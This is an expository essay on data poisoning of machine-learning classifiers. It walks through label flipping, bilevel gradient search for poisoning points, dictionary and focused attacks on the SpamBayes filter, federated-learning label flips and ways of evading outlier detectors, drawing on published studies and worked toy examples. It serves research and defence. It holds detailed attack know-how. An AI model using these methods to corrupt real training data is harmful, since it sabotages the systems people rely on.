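# Black-box data poisoning: does automated search remove the attacker's need to study the dataset?

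## Data poisoning and the claim that search replaces study

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model by adding or altering some of its training examples. The victim trains on them as usual, and the resulting model makes errors that suit the attacker. Attackers often have the opportunity to do this because model builders take data from sources they do not control, such as web pages, spam reports and malware samples sent in by strangers. For example, PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malware in PDF files, let users correct its classifications. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that a malicious user could gradually poison the tool by submitting wrong corrections.

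The attacker still has to decide what the bad examples should look like. A person can study the dataset and exploit whatever seems easy to confuse, such as handwritten 1s and 7s. Alternatively, a program can search by trying a candidate example, training a model on it, measuring the damage and adjusting the candidate. Researchers call this bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation problem (choosing the bad examples) contains another (training the model). The claim that search removes the need to study the data combines several separate claims, and loose vocabulary makes them seem more closely connected than they are. The reasoning behind it is that the program works from numbers alone.

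### One bad example in a small classifier

Suppose a mail filter looks only at the number of suspicious words in a message. Its owner trains it on six old messages, the training set. Three are legitimate and contain 1, 2 and 3 suspicious words, and three are spam and contain 7, 8 and 9. Each message has a label, $y$, which is −1 for legitimate mail and +1 for spam. For a message with $x$ suspicious words, the filter computes a score $wx + b$ and treats the message as spam if the score is above zero.

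Training means choosing $w$ and $b$, and for that the owner needs a measure of how wrong any given choice is. This measure is the loss. A simple one adds up the squared gaps between score and label:

$$L(w,b) = \sum_i (w x_i + b - y_i)^2$$

For the six messages, the loss is smallest at about $w = 0.31$ and $b = -1.55$. The score then crosses zero at $x = 5$, which is the decision boundary, and all six messages fall on the correct side of it.

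Now an attacker adds a seventh message, with 20 suspicious words and the label "legitimate". Under the old $w$ and $b$ it scores about 4.7 against a label of −1, which adds about 32 to the loss, while the six clean messages together contribute only 0.4. Training therefore flattens the line to shrink that one term, and the boundary moves from 5 suspicious words to about 14. The filter now lets through all three spam messages in its training set.

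| Seventh message, with the label "legitimate" | Decision boundary | Errors on the six clean messages |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 0 |
| 9 suspicious words | 6.3 | 0 |
| 12 suspicious words | 7.2 | 1 |
| 20 suspicious words | 14.1 | 3 |

The seventh message is a poisoning point. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the training set, here one message in seven. Every poisoned row of the table has the same false label, so only the point's position determines whether the message is harmless or ruinous. The attacker uses the search to find a ruinous position.

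The toy example exaggerates the effect because squared loss is unusually sensitive to far-away points and one in seven is a very high poisoning rate. But the effect does not depend on either. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) plotted it for logistic regression, another simple classifier, on points in a plane. They confined the attacker to a box around the data. One mislabelled point inside the box still tilted the classifier's boundary, and the error on held-back examples depended on where that point was.

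### Kinds of attack

An availability attack, such as the one on the toy filter, raises the model's overall error until ordinary users can no longer rely on it. A targeted attack causes specific errors and leaves the model otherwise working. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) gives the example of Venomave, which changes how a speech recogniser transcribes one digit spoken by one particular person.

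A backdoor is behaviour that the attacker plants in training and later switches on with a trigger. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from a targeted attack, which gets one chosen image misclassified. A backdoor gets any image misclassified once it carries the right patch, but somebody has to put the patch on the input after the model is in use. A targeted attacker needs no further access after poisoning the data.

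A poisoning attack is "clean-label" if every altered example still appears correctly labelled to a person, whatever the attacker's goal. The toy poison is not clean-label, because anyone who opened the seventh message would see spam marked as legitimate. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) illustrates an attack that is both clean-label and targeted. Faint changes to a few training images make the model call one untouched photograph of a parrot a dog, while it still recognises eagles and owls as birds. Because clean-label attacks can have different goals, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists them under both violations of availability and violations of integrity (specific errors in a model that otherwise works). In a label flip, by contrast, the attacker changes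 only the label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as label modification.

### Three meanings of "black-box"

In security, "black-box" describes what the attacker knows. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) lists four things an attacker might know about a victim: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and collects a surrogate dataset from a similar source to use in place of the victim's. A black-box attacker has no substantial knowledge of any of the four and can only send queries to the model.

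Other authors define "black-box" differently. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) applies the term to a poisoner who lacks the training data and the parameters but can know the features and the algorithm and obtain a substitute dataset. Biggio and Roli call that attacker gray-box. Huang and colleagues poisoned models on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training procedure, and they rightly call it a black-box victim. But they could see the training data, which they uploaded themselves from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. A stricter black-box attack would have to work without knowledge of either the model or the training data.

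Even then, Biggio and Roli observe, an attacker who knows what a classifier is for still knows roughly what kind of data it was trained on. For example, someone attacking a model that tells animals apart can assume that its makers trained it on pictures of those animals.

In optimisation, "black-box" also describes a method of search. A black-box optimiser submits candidates and sees only their scores. It has no gradient, which would show which small change raises the score fastest. This works reasonably well for evasion attacks, in which the attacker disguises an input to fool a finished model; Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Poisoning takes far more computation, because scoring each candidate means training a model again. Muñoz-González and colleagues reject black-box optimisation of the bilevel problem as too computationally demanding,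 and instead compute gradients by working back through the training process. An attacker may therefore know nothing about the victim's model and still need complete access to a surrogate model of their own. Security researchers would call this attack black-box, even though it isn't in the optimisation sense.

In a looser usage, the black box is the dataset itself, and the attacker can poison any dataset without understanding its contents. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to this. Its method is for people who want to make their own data useless to companies that scrape it from social media. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues write that earlier methods needed the complete dataset to train a surrogate network, whereas theirs generates perturbations without access to the broader dataset. They describe these perturbations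 as generic and applicable across different datasets. This is a strong claim, but it concerns one family of perturbations and does not show that bilevel search can also work without the broader dataset. In fact, they present their method as a way to avoid the data requirements of earlier attacks.

### Two meanings of "hand-crafted"

Some poisoning attacks are built by a person who goes through the data, notices that two classes look alike and designs poison around them. Readers will probably take "hand-crafted attack" to mean this, but in the literature on neural networks the phrase usually means something else.

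Huang and colleagues write that earlier attacks on neural networks relied on "hand-crafted heuristics" because most researchers thought the full bilevel problem intractable for deep models. Their main example is feature collision, in which the attacker alters a training image so that the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a chosen target image, while the pixels stay close to the original. A network that later learns from the altered image tends to give the target the same label as that image. The human-designed part is a general objective that approximates the effect of training with less computation. A computer then optimises that objective on whatever images it receives, so no one needs to look for similar classes in the dataset. Goldblum and colleagues similarly describe poisoning in general as a bilevel problem and the other methods as heuristic approaches to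 it.

Huang and colleagues are comparing two automated methods when they say that the mechanisms of their poisons are learned rather than hand-crafted, and show that these poisons beat feature collision. We can infer little from this result about how the search would fare against a person who had studied CIFAR-10 carefully, since no such person took part. Their description of the method as "general-purpose" refers to the ways a victim may train and the goals an attacker may have, not to datasets.

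### From spam filters to a general formulation

Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006–2010, and each targeted a particular kind of system. Newsome and colleagues misled software that generated signatures for detecting malware. Rubinstein and colleagues injected junk traffic into a network so that an anomaly detector would misjudge what traffic was normal. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns which words mark a message as spam. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to classify the victim's real correspondence as spam.

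The SpamBayes attack came in two versions. An attacker with a sample of the victim's legitimate mail could imitate its mix of words, while one without a sample could use a dictionary of likely words. In 2008, the dictionary version already required no study of the victim's data, even though people designed it for a single application without bilevel search.

The change came when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated poisoning a widely used type of classifier as an optimisation problem and used gradient ascent to solve it. They say that earlier poisoning research had covered only simple anomaly detectors, which is a little unfair to the SpamBayes work, whose lead author was Nelson. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues start their history with attacks on specific applications, call the 2012 method "more systematic", and reserve "more general"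 for the 2017 work of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which extended the approach to neural networks and to problems with more than two classes. In this account, generality means covering more learning algorithms and more attack goals. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their method on a respectable range of data (spam, malware and handwritten digits), but they did not claim that it would succeed on every dataset.

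### The three claims

The argument that search replaces study can now be split into its parts:

1. Nobody need choose poisoning points by eye.
2. Similar data can replace the victim's data.
3. The search works on any dataset.

There is good evidence that attackers don't need to choose examples by eye. Biggio and colleagues start from an arbitrary example of the class under attack, flip its label and use the gradient to move it. Huang and colleagues take the first images in the relevant class and use a program to alter them. Neither group looked for promising examples. People still made the larger choices, such as which classes to set against each other, but these are easy to overlook when the description of an attack starts where the program takes over.

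In the founding paper, Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training set. They concede that this is generally unrealistic and suggest that a real attacker could use a surrogate set drawn from the same distribution, but their experiments do not test that substitution. Years later, Goldblum and colleagues still listed the matter as an open problem, noting that existing attacks of this type implicitly assume knowledge of the whole dataset.

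The claim about any dataset goes further than anything these authors say, and evidence that a program can choose the poisoning points does not support it. The best point available may do little damage, whether a person or a search finds it.

The toy filter illustrates this. Suppose the mail system rejects every message with more than nine suspicious words, so that the attacker can add only a message with a count from 0 to 9. A program can try all ten counts with both labels, retraining the filter each time. The boundary stays between 3.4 and 6.3, and the filter still classifies all six clean messages correctly, so the attack fails even though the search tried every option. An attacker could learn this by running the search, without studying a single message, but would need the victim's training set or a substitute close enough to give the same result.

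## Attacks designed by hand around classes that look alike

A person who designs poison by hand starts by choosing classes. If a model already struggles to tell two classes apart, a modest number of wrong labels ought to be enough to merge them. The usual tool for finding such a pair is the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model takes each class for each of the others. Here is an invented one for a clean digit classifier, tested on 1,000 images of each of four digits:

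| True digit | Model answers 0 | Model answers 1 | Model answers 4 | Model answers 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 994 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 991 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 988 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 968 |

The largest number off the diagonal is 24, for 7s that the model mistakes for 1s, while it mistakes 1s for 7s only 6 times. The attacker therefore picks 7 as the source class (the examples to be misclassified) and 1 as the target class (the label they should receive). They relabel every 7 as 1 in the part of the training data they control, without changing the images. The victim then trains on the poisoned and clean data together. If the new model mistook another 250 of the 7s for 1s, its recall for 7s (the share of true 7s it gets right) would fall from 96.8% to 71.8%, while the rows for 0 and 4 would hardly change.

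An attacker without a clean model can guess what its confusion matrix would show, since anyone who reads handwriting could predict that 7s and 1s are easily confused. Studying the dataset may amount to reading a list of class names. But the matrix records the errors a model makes when nobody is attacking it, and the attacker has to assume that poison will do the most damage to the same pairs of classes.

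### Do confusable pairs break more easily?

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. In federated learning, many participants train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own examples and sends the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them and sends the average back. The server never sees the examples, so a malicious participant can freely relabel its own.

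Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 participants, five of whom took part in each of 200 training rounds. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained a model without poison, counted its mistakes, and chose one pair of classes that it often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between. The malicious participants, between 2% and 50% of the total, relabelled all their examples of one class in the pair as the other. If 10% of participants are malicious, for example, they relabel a tenth of the dogs in CIFAR-10, or about 1% of all training labels.

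| Source → target | Clean mistakes | Recall lost, 30% malicious | Recall lost, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 48.3 points | 70.5 points |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 36.3 points | 54.7 points |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 49.5 points | 69.2 points |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 40.3 points | 42.0 points |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 28.7 points | 58.9 points |
| Shirt → T-shirt/top | 118 | 19.9 points | 43.4 points |

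The clean model misclassified dogs as cats about twelve times as often as it misclassified airplanes as birds, yet attacks on the two pairs reduced recall by almost the same amount. In Fashion-MNIST, the most confusable of the three pairs was not the most damaged at either of these two shares. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that an attack is not necessarily more effective on classes the clean model often confuses, and that the attacker may have difficulty finding the most vulnerable pair.

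Their measure, the loss in percentage points, slightly understates the damage to look-alike classes, however, because it ignores their lower starting recall. With 30% malicious participants, recall for dogs fell by 49.5 points to 19.7%, so it must have started at 69.2%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs, so the loss could not grow further. Airplanes had higher recall to begin with, around 82% in runs whose last round happened to include no attacker. At the 30% level, dogs lost about 72% of their starting recall and airplanes about 60%. In Fashion-MNIST, the same correction does not support the intuition that look-alike classes are easier to attack, since shirts lost roughly a quarter of their recall and trousers over 40%.

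Three pairs per dataset are also too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, and the results are noisy even when averaged over ten runs. For example, the loss for trousers jumped from 2.4 points at 20% malicious participants to 40.3 points at 30%. Timing seems to have mattered more than the choice of pair. The three CIFAR-10 attacks differed by about four points when 10% of participants were malicious. When at least one attacker took part in the last round, recall ended 12 points lower on average in CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower in Fashion-MNIST than when none did. Poisoning that stopped after round 75 had almost no effect on the finished model.

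*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) tested the textbook pair by relabelling 7s as 1s in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The attack did little harm when the data was spread evenly over 100 participants, even with plain averaging and no defence. Relabelling dogs as cats in CIFAR-10 did far more harm. To explain the weak effect on MNIST, Jebreel and colleagues point to the simplicity of the digits and the small model they used for them. They tried only one pair in each dataset, so their results cannot separate the effect of the pair from that of the dataset.

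There is better evidence that resemblance helps an attacker choose the target class once the source is fixed. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, consider someone who needs a stop sign misread and does not care what the model takes it for. Their program averages the network's internal features over each class, giving a vector $\mu_c$ for class $c$, and measures the distance between two classes as

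$$AD(c,c') = \lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert_2$$

The attack picks the target class nearest to the source. A nearer target requires a smaller change to the model, which is more likely to survive averaging with honest participants' updates. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) gives much the same intuition. Sun and colleagues report a 1.8-fold improvement in their hardest case, where the attacker rarely took part. Their attacker can also rescale the update before sending it, so relabelling alone may not account for the whole gain.

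This need not contradict Tolpegin and colleagues, who changed the source and the target together. Resemblance could be a poor way to find the class that is easiest to attack but still a good way to choose the wrong label for it. Spotting the resemblance also no longer requires a person. Sun and colleagues estimate the distances from the shared model's parameters when the attacker lacks examples of the other classes.

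Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found a similar pattern with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. A program altered 1% of the training images to get one test image misclassified, and they tried every wrong class. For pictures of ships, the average success rate was 67% with the hardest wrong class and 93% with the easiest. They also measured the smallest single step in the clean model's parameters that would produce the wrong answer. In eight of the ten source classes, the easiest wrong class needed a smaller step than the hardest. These attacks changed no labels and assumed full knowledge of the victim, so they are only indirect evidence about label flips.

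Xu and colleagues also trained clean models repeatedly and recorded how consistently they classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks on airplanes succeeded 47% of the time for the most consistent images and 94% for the least consistent. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on less consistent images that the finished model classified with almost complete confidence. A confusion matrix counts these images as correct, so it does not show that they are vulnerable. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues suspect that their model had not learned that dataset well enough for its training history to be informative.

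### Choosing words for a spam filter

The 2008 attack on SpamBayes relied on an insight about vocabulary rather than classes. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would always train on the message as spam. The attack emails really were spam, so the attacker needed no false labels.

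SpamBayes gives each word a raw score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

Here $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ is the same share for legitimate messages. The filter moves each score towards a neutral value, most strongly for rare words. It then combines the most informative scores to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

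In an invented example, the victim has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "subcontractor" occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and one of the spam messages, so its raw score is about 0.05. After the victim trains on 100 attack emails that contain the word, its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 200 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages, also starts at 0.05 but rises only to 0.35. The specialised words that distinguish a particular person's mail therefore take the fewest attack emails to corrupt.

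The dictionary attack uses no such knowledge. Nelson and colleagues filled attack emails with the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary, or with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It worked better than the spelling dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Choosing it takes some knowledge of how people write, which the attacker can get without seeing any of the victim's mail.

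In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses words it might contain, like the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated the guessing. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 (6%, although they give the figure as 16%), guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

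In both attacks, adding another word to the attack email cannot hurt the attacker, because the scores of different words do not affect each other and raising any word's score never makes a message look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the target should therefore include every word, while one who knows the target can achieve the same effect with a much shorter email.

Studying the victim's mail also makes the attack harder to notice. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack was conspicuous because it contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects messages that do too much harm. In a small test, it caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not identify the focused emails, because the message they are meant to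 affect has not yet arrived.

### Concealment and influence

A badly written 7 labeled 1 looks like an honest mistake, but a 0 labeled 1 does not. A hand-designed attack that flips labels between look-alike classes therefore has a good chance of getting past a human reviewer. It may also change the model more than other label flips do, depending on how the model learns.

For the loss that most neural classifiers use, cross-entropy, Jebreel and colleagues derive the pull of one example on the model's output for class $i$:

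$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Suppose an attacker adds an ambiguous 7 with the label 1, and the model already gives "1" a probability of 0.3. The pull towards "1" has size 0.7. If the 7 is crisp and the model gives "1" a probability of only 0.001, the pull has size 0.999. A less believable label therefore pulls harder, but the size of the pull never exceeds 1. Squared loss has no such limit, which is why the message with 20 suspicious words did so much damage to the toy filter.

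Relabelling an existing example works slightly differently because it also removes the correct label. Whatever the model's probabilities were, $y_i$ changes by exactly 1 for each of the two classes, so the error for each also changes by exactly 1. At that moment, a crisp 7 has no advantage over an ambiguous one through the error term. An advantage can still come from the example's features, because the change to each weight is the error multiplied by a feature value.

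The toy filter shows the difference between moving a boundary and causing errors. The first two rows below use its original six messages. In the last two rows, the legitimate and spam messages are closer together. In each case the attacker changes one spam label to "legitimate", and errors are counted against the true labels.

| Suspicious words in legitimate mail / spam | Relabelled message | Boundary before → after | Errors |
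|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 / 7, 8, 9 | 7 words | 5.00 → 6.38 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 / 7, 8, 9 | 9 words | 5.00 → 6.93 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 6 words | 5.50 → 6.23 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 8 words | 5.50 → 6.96 | 1 |

In both datasets, relabelling the most distant spam message moves the boundary further. But in the first, the boundary moves through an empty gap, while in the second even the smallest move puts a message on the wrong side. The look-alike intuition is partly right, because similar classes have examples close to the boundary, so a small shift can do harm. If the classes are far apart, the attacker needs a large shift, and distant or numerous poisoning points become more valuable.

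An attacker can also use a program to find this balance. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, study a classifier whose loss is $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is its score. Flipping the label of an example with a correct score of 3 raises its loss from 0 to 4, while an example with a score of 0.2 goes only from 0.8 to 1.2. One of their methods looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly but a retrained classifier can fit well. The first condition favours examples far from the boundary between the classes, but a lone false label deep inside the wrong class may fail the second. Xiao and colleagues give the attacker the complete training set, so their program replaces inspection by eye but still needs the data. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) also calculates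 which labels to flip, and reports that altering 5% of labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

The attacker may have to hide the damage as well as the poisoned examples. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), label flipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was more noticeable in ordinary test scores than backdoors were. Confining the flips to one pair of classes makes the damage less noticeable in those scores. Tolpegin and colleagues' model stopped recognising dogs altogether, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

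The damage is even harder to notice when the source class is rare, because misclassifying every example in it lowers overall accuracy by no more than its share of the test examples. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of all training labels, after which the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, which is puzzling because trucks made up about 3% of the training data. If the test data had the same mix, misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by almost three points, unless the clean model was already misclassifying most of them.

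If nobody screens the data and the loss keeps growing with distance, an attacker who can add points should put them far from the genuine data. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) shows that the victim's error rises as a poisoning point moves away, but also that filters for unusual examples can catch such points. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, likewise found that a very simple outlier detector often exposed attacks optimised for maximum damage. To help the attacker avoid detection, they added a penalty for unusual points to the objective. Each point then does less harm, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that the attacker needs more of them to reach the same goal. Plausible mislabelling of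 look-alike classes therefore suits an attacker who controls many examples and expects someone to check them.

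## How bilevel search finds a poisoning point

Bilevel search changes an example's content, which a label flip leaves alone. The attacker gives a new example a fixed label, and a program adjusts the content (an image's pixels, for instance) to make the trained model perform as badly as possible. The 2012 paper that used this approach against support vector machines won a Test of Time award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning.

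### The outer and inner problems

The attacker starts with a training set $D_{tr}$, a separate validation set $D_{val}$ and a label $y_c$ for the poisoning point. The unknown is the point's content, $x_c$. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Muñoz-González and colleagues use, the outer problem is

$$\max_{x_c \in \Phi} \; L(D_{val}, \hat w)$$

and the inner problem is

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, w)$$

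The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\hat w$ that minimise the victim's training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean data plus the poisoning point. The outer problem is to choose $x_c$ to maximise the resulting model's loss $L$ on the validation data. The set $\Phi$ contains the values the attacker may use, such as pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. The validation data does not include the poisoning point, so $x_c$ affects the outer loss only by changing $\hat w$.

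The attacker measures the damage on separate data because the aim is to cause errors on new inputs, not just on the training examples. They use a loss rather than a count of errors because a count often stays the same when the model changes slightly. In the toy spam filter, for example, the message with 9 suspicious words moved the boundary without causing an error, so a program using only the error count could not have detected this progress.

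The attacker also uses the validation set to specify the goal. To make a model read 8s as 3s, Muñoz-González and colleagues fill the validation set with 8s, label them 3, and have the program minimise the loss instead of maximising it. The inner problem stays the same. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can adapt the bilevel formulation to targeted attacks and backdoors as well as availability attacks.

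### Computing the gradient

To improve $x_c$, the program needs the gradient of the validation loss, which it can get from one trained model by implicit differentiation. Estimating the gradient by changing one number in $x_c$ at a time and retraining would require 784 extra training runs per step for an MNIST digit, one for each pixel.

By the chain rule, the effect of $x_c$ on the validation loss is its effect on the parameters multiplied by their effect on the loss:

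$$\nabla_{x_c} L = \left(\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\top} \nabla_w L$$

The difficult part is $\partial \hat w / \partial x_c$, because training is usually a procedure with no explicit formula for its result. However, $\hat w$ lies at a minimum of the training loss, where the slope is zero:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, \hat w) = 0$$

This must still hold after the attacker moves the point and the victim retrains. A small move in $x_c$ affects the slope directly and also through the change in $\hat w$. The two effects have to cancel:

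$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\top} \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = 0$$

Solving this for $\partial \hat w / \partial x_c$ and substituting the answer into the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\,(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

The factor on the right, $\nabla_w L$, measures how much the validation loss changes with each of the model's parameters. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. If the loss curves sharply, the clean data keeps the poison from moving the parameters much. The factor on the left measures how much the poisoning point's pull on the parameters changes as the point moves. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the slope of the loss.

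An attacker can compute the left-hand factor from the poisoning point and the trained model alone. But the Hessian has a term for every training example, and $\nabla_w L$ depends on the validation set, so the full calculation uses all of the attacker's data.

Mehra and Hamm (2019) state the usual assumptions behind this formula in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*. The inner problem must have exactly one solution, and the Hessian must have an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies both assumptions, but neural networks generally do not. The computation needed to invert the Hessian also grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For both reasons, attacks on neural networks need another way to obtain the gradient.

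The program then uses the gradient in a loop:

1. Copy a genuine example and give it the wrong label.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus this point.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's content.
4. Move the point a short distance in that direction.
5. If a value falls outside the allowed range, replace it with the nearest allowed value. This is called projection.
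6. Return to step 2, and stop when the validation loss no longer rises by more than a small threshold.

To make several poisoning points, the program can go through them repeatedly, adjusting one while it holds the others fixed.

### A search by hand

Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin, $y = wx$, to two clean training points, (1, 1) and (2, 2). Without poison, the best fit is $w = 1$. The attacker adds a point $(x, -1)$, may choose any $x$ from 0 to 3, and measures the damage at the validation point (1, 1). The training loss is

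$$\mathcal{L} = (w-1)^2 + (2w-2)^2 + (wx+1)^2$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{5 - x}{5 + x^2}$$

If the search starts at $x = 1$, training gives $w = 2/3$. The model predicts 0.667 at the validation point instead of 1, so the validation loss is $(0.667 - 1)^2 = 0.111$. The three factors of the gradient are:

| Factor | Formula | Value at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
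| Change in the poison's pull | $2(2xw + 1)$ | 4.667 |
| Curvature of the training loss | $2(5 + x^2)$ | 12 |
| Response of the validation loss to $w$ | $2(w - 1)$ | −0.667 |

The slope is therefore $-4.667 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times (-0.667) = 0.259$. It is positive, so the program increases $x$. If it moves the point by three times the slope in each round, the search goes like this:

| Round | $x$ | $w$ | Validation loss | Slope | Proposed $x$ | $x$ after projection |
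|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.259 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.395 | 0.366 | 0.357 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.164 | 0.699 | 0.247 | 3.59 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.143 | 0.735 | 0.227 | 3.68 | 3.00 |

In the fourth round, projection returns the point to where it already was, so the search stops. The program must recompute the slope after every step because each slope is accurate only near the point where it was computed. Extrapolating from the slope at $x = 1$ gives a loss of 0.370 at $x = 2$, but the actual loss is 0.444.

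The search found this poison without anyone inspecting the two clean points, but someone had to supply the data, the label and the limit on $x$, and each of them affects the result. With the label +1 instead of −1, the highest loss in the allowed range is only 0.184. Without the upper limit on $x$, the search could continue to about 10.5, where the loss is 1.098. If the training set contained 100 copies of each clean point, the search would still end at $x = 3$, but the loss there would be only 0.0006, because the curvature would be so high that one poisoning point could hardly move the line.

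In regression, the program can also search for the label, because the label is a number. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), a paper on poisoning linear regression, applies the same optimality condition to the label as to the features and uses the gradient to update both. In the example above, the slope with respect to the label is −0.111 at the start, so the program would push the label below −1, and the attacker would have to set a limit for the label as well. A class label such as "7" or "1" can't change by small amounts, so a gradient can't be used to update it directly. This is one reason attacks on classifiers usually fix the label in advance.

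### One mislabelled digit among a hundred

Biggio and colleagues applied this kind of search to support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them, while allowing some training examples to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Examples beyond the margin on the correct side don't affect the boundary.

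This makes the search more likely to fail than in the least-squares example. If the poisoning point moves to where examples have no influence, its gradient becomes zero and the search stops. The derivative formulas also hold only until a training example moves onto, off or across the margin. Biggio and colleagues therefore took many tiny steps and updated the previous SVM solution after each one instead of retraining from scratch.

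They tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, they trained a linear SVM on 100 images and used 500 others for validation. In the runs they present as examples, one poisoning point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search started from a copy of a genuine digit with the wrong label, so the first measurement in each run gives the effect of an ordinary mislabelled image. Altering the image raised the error rate much more than the wrong label alone.

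Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) qualify this result in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a book chapter that presents the same experiments. For the single-point attacks, they ran the search five times from different starting points and kept the best result. When they averaged over several runs without restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error rate of 15–20%. The results also varied considerably between runs, which they attribute to the small training and validation sets.

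Restarting is a reasonable tactic for this attacker, who has the victim's training data and can rehearse the attack as often as they like. But a good run still needed to poison one image in a hundred, and an attacker who tries only once should expect to need several times as many.

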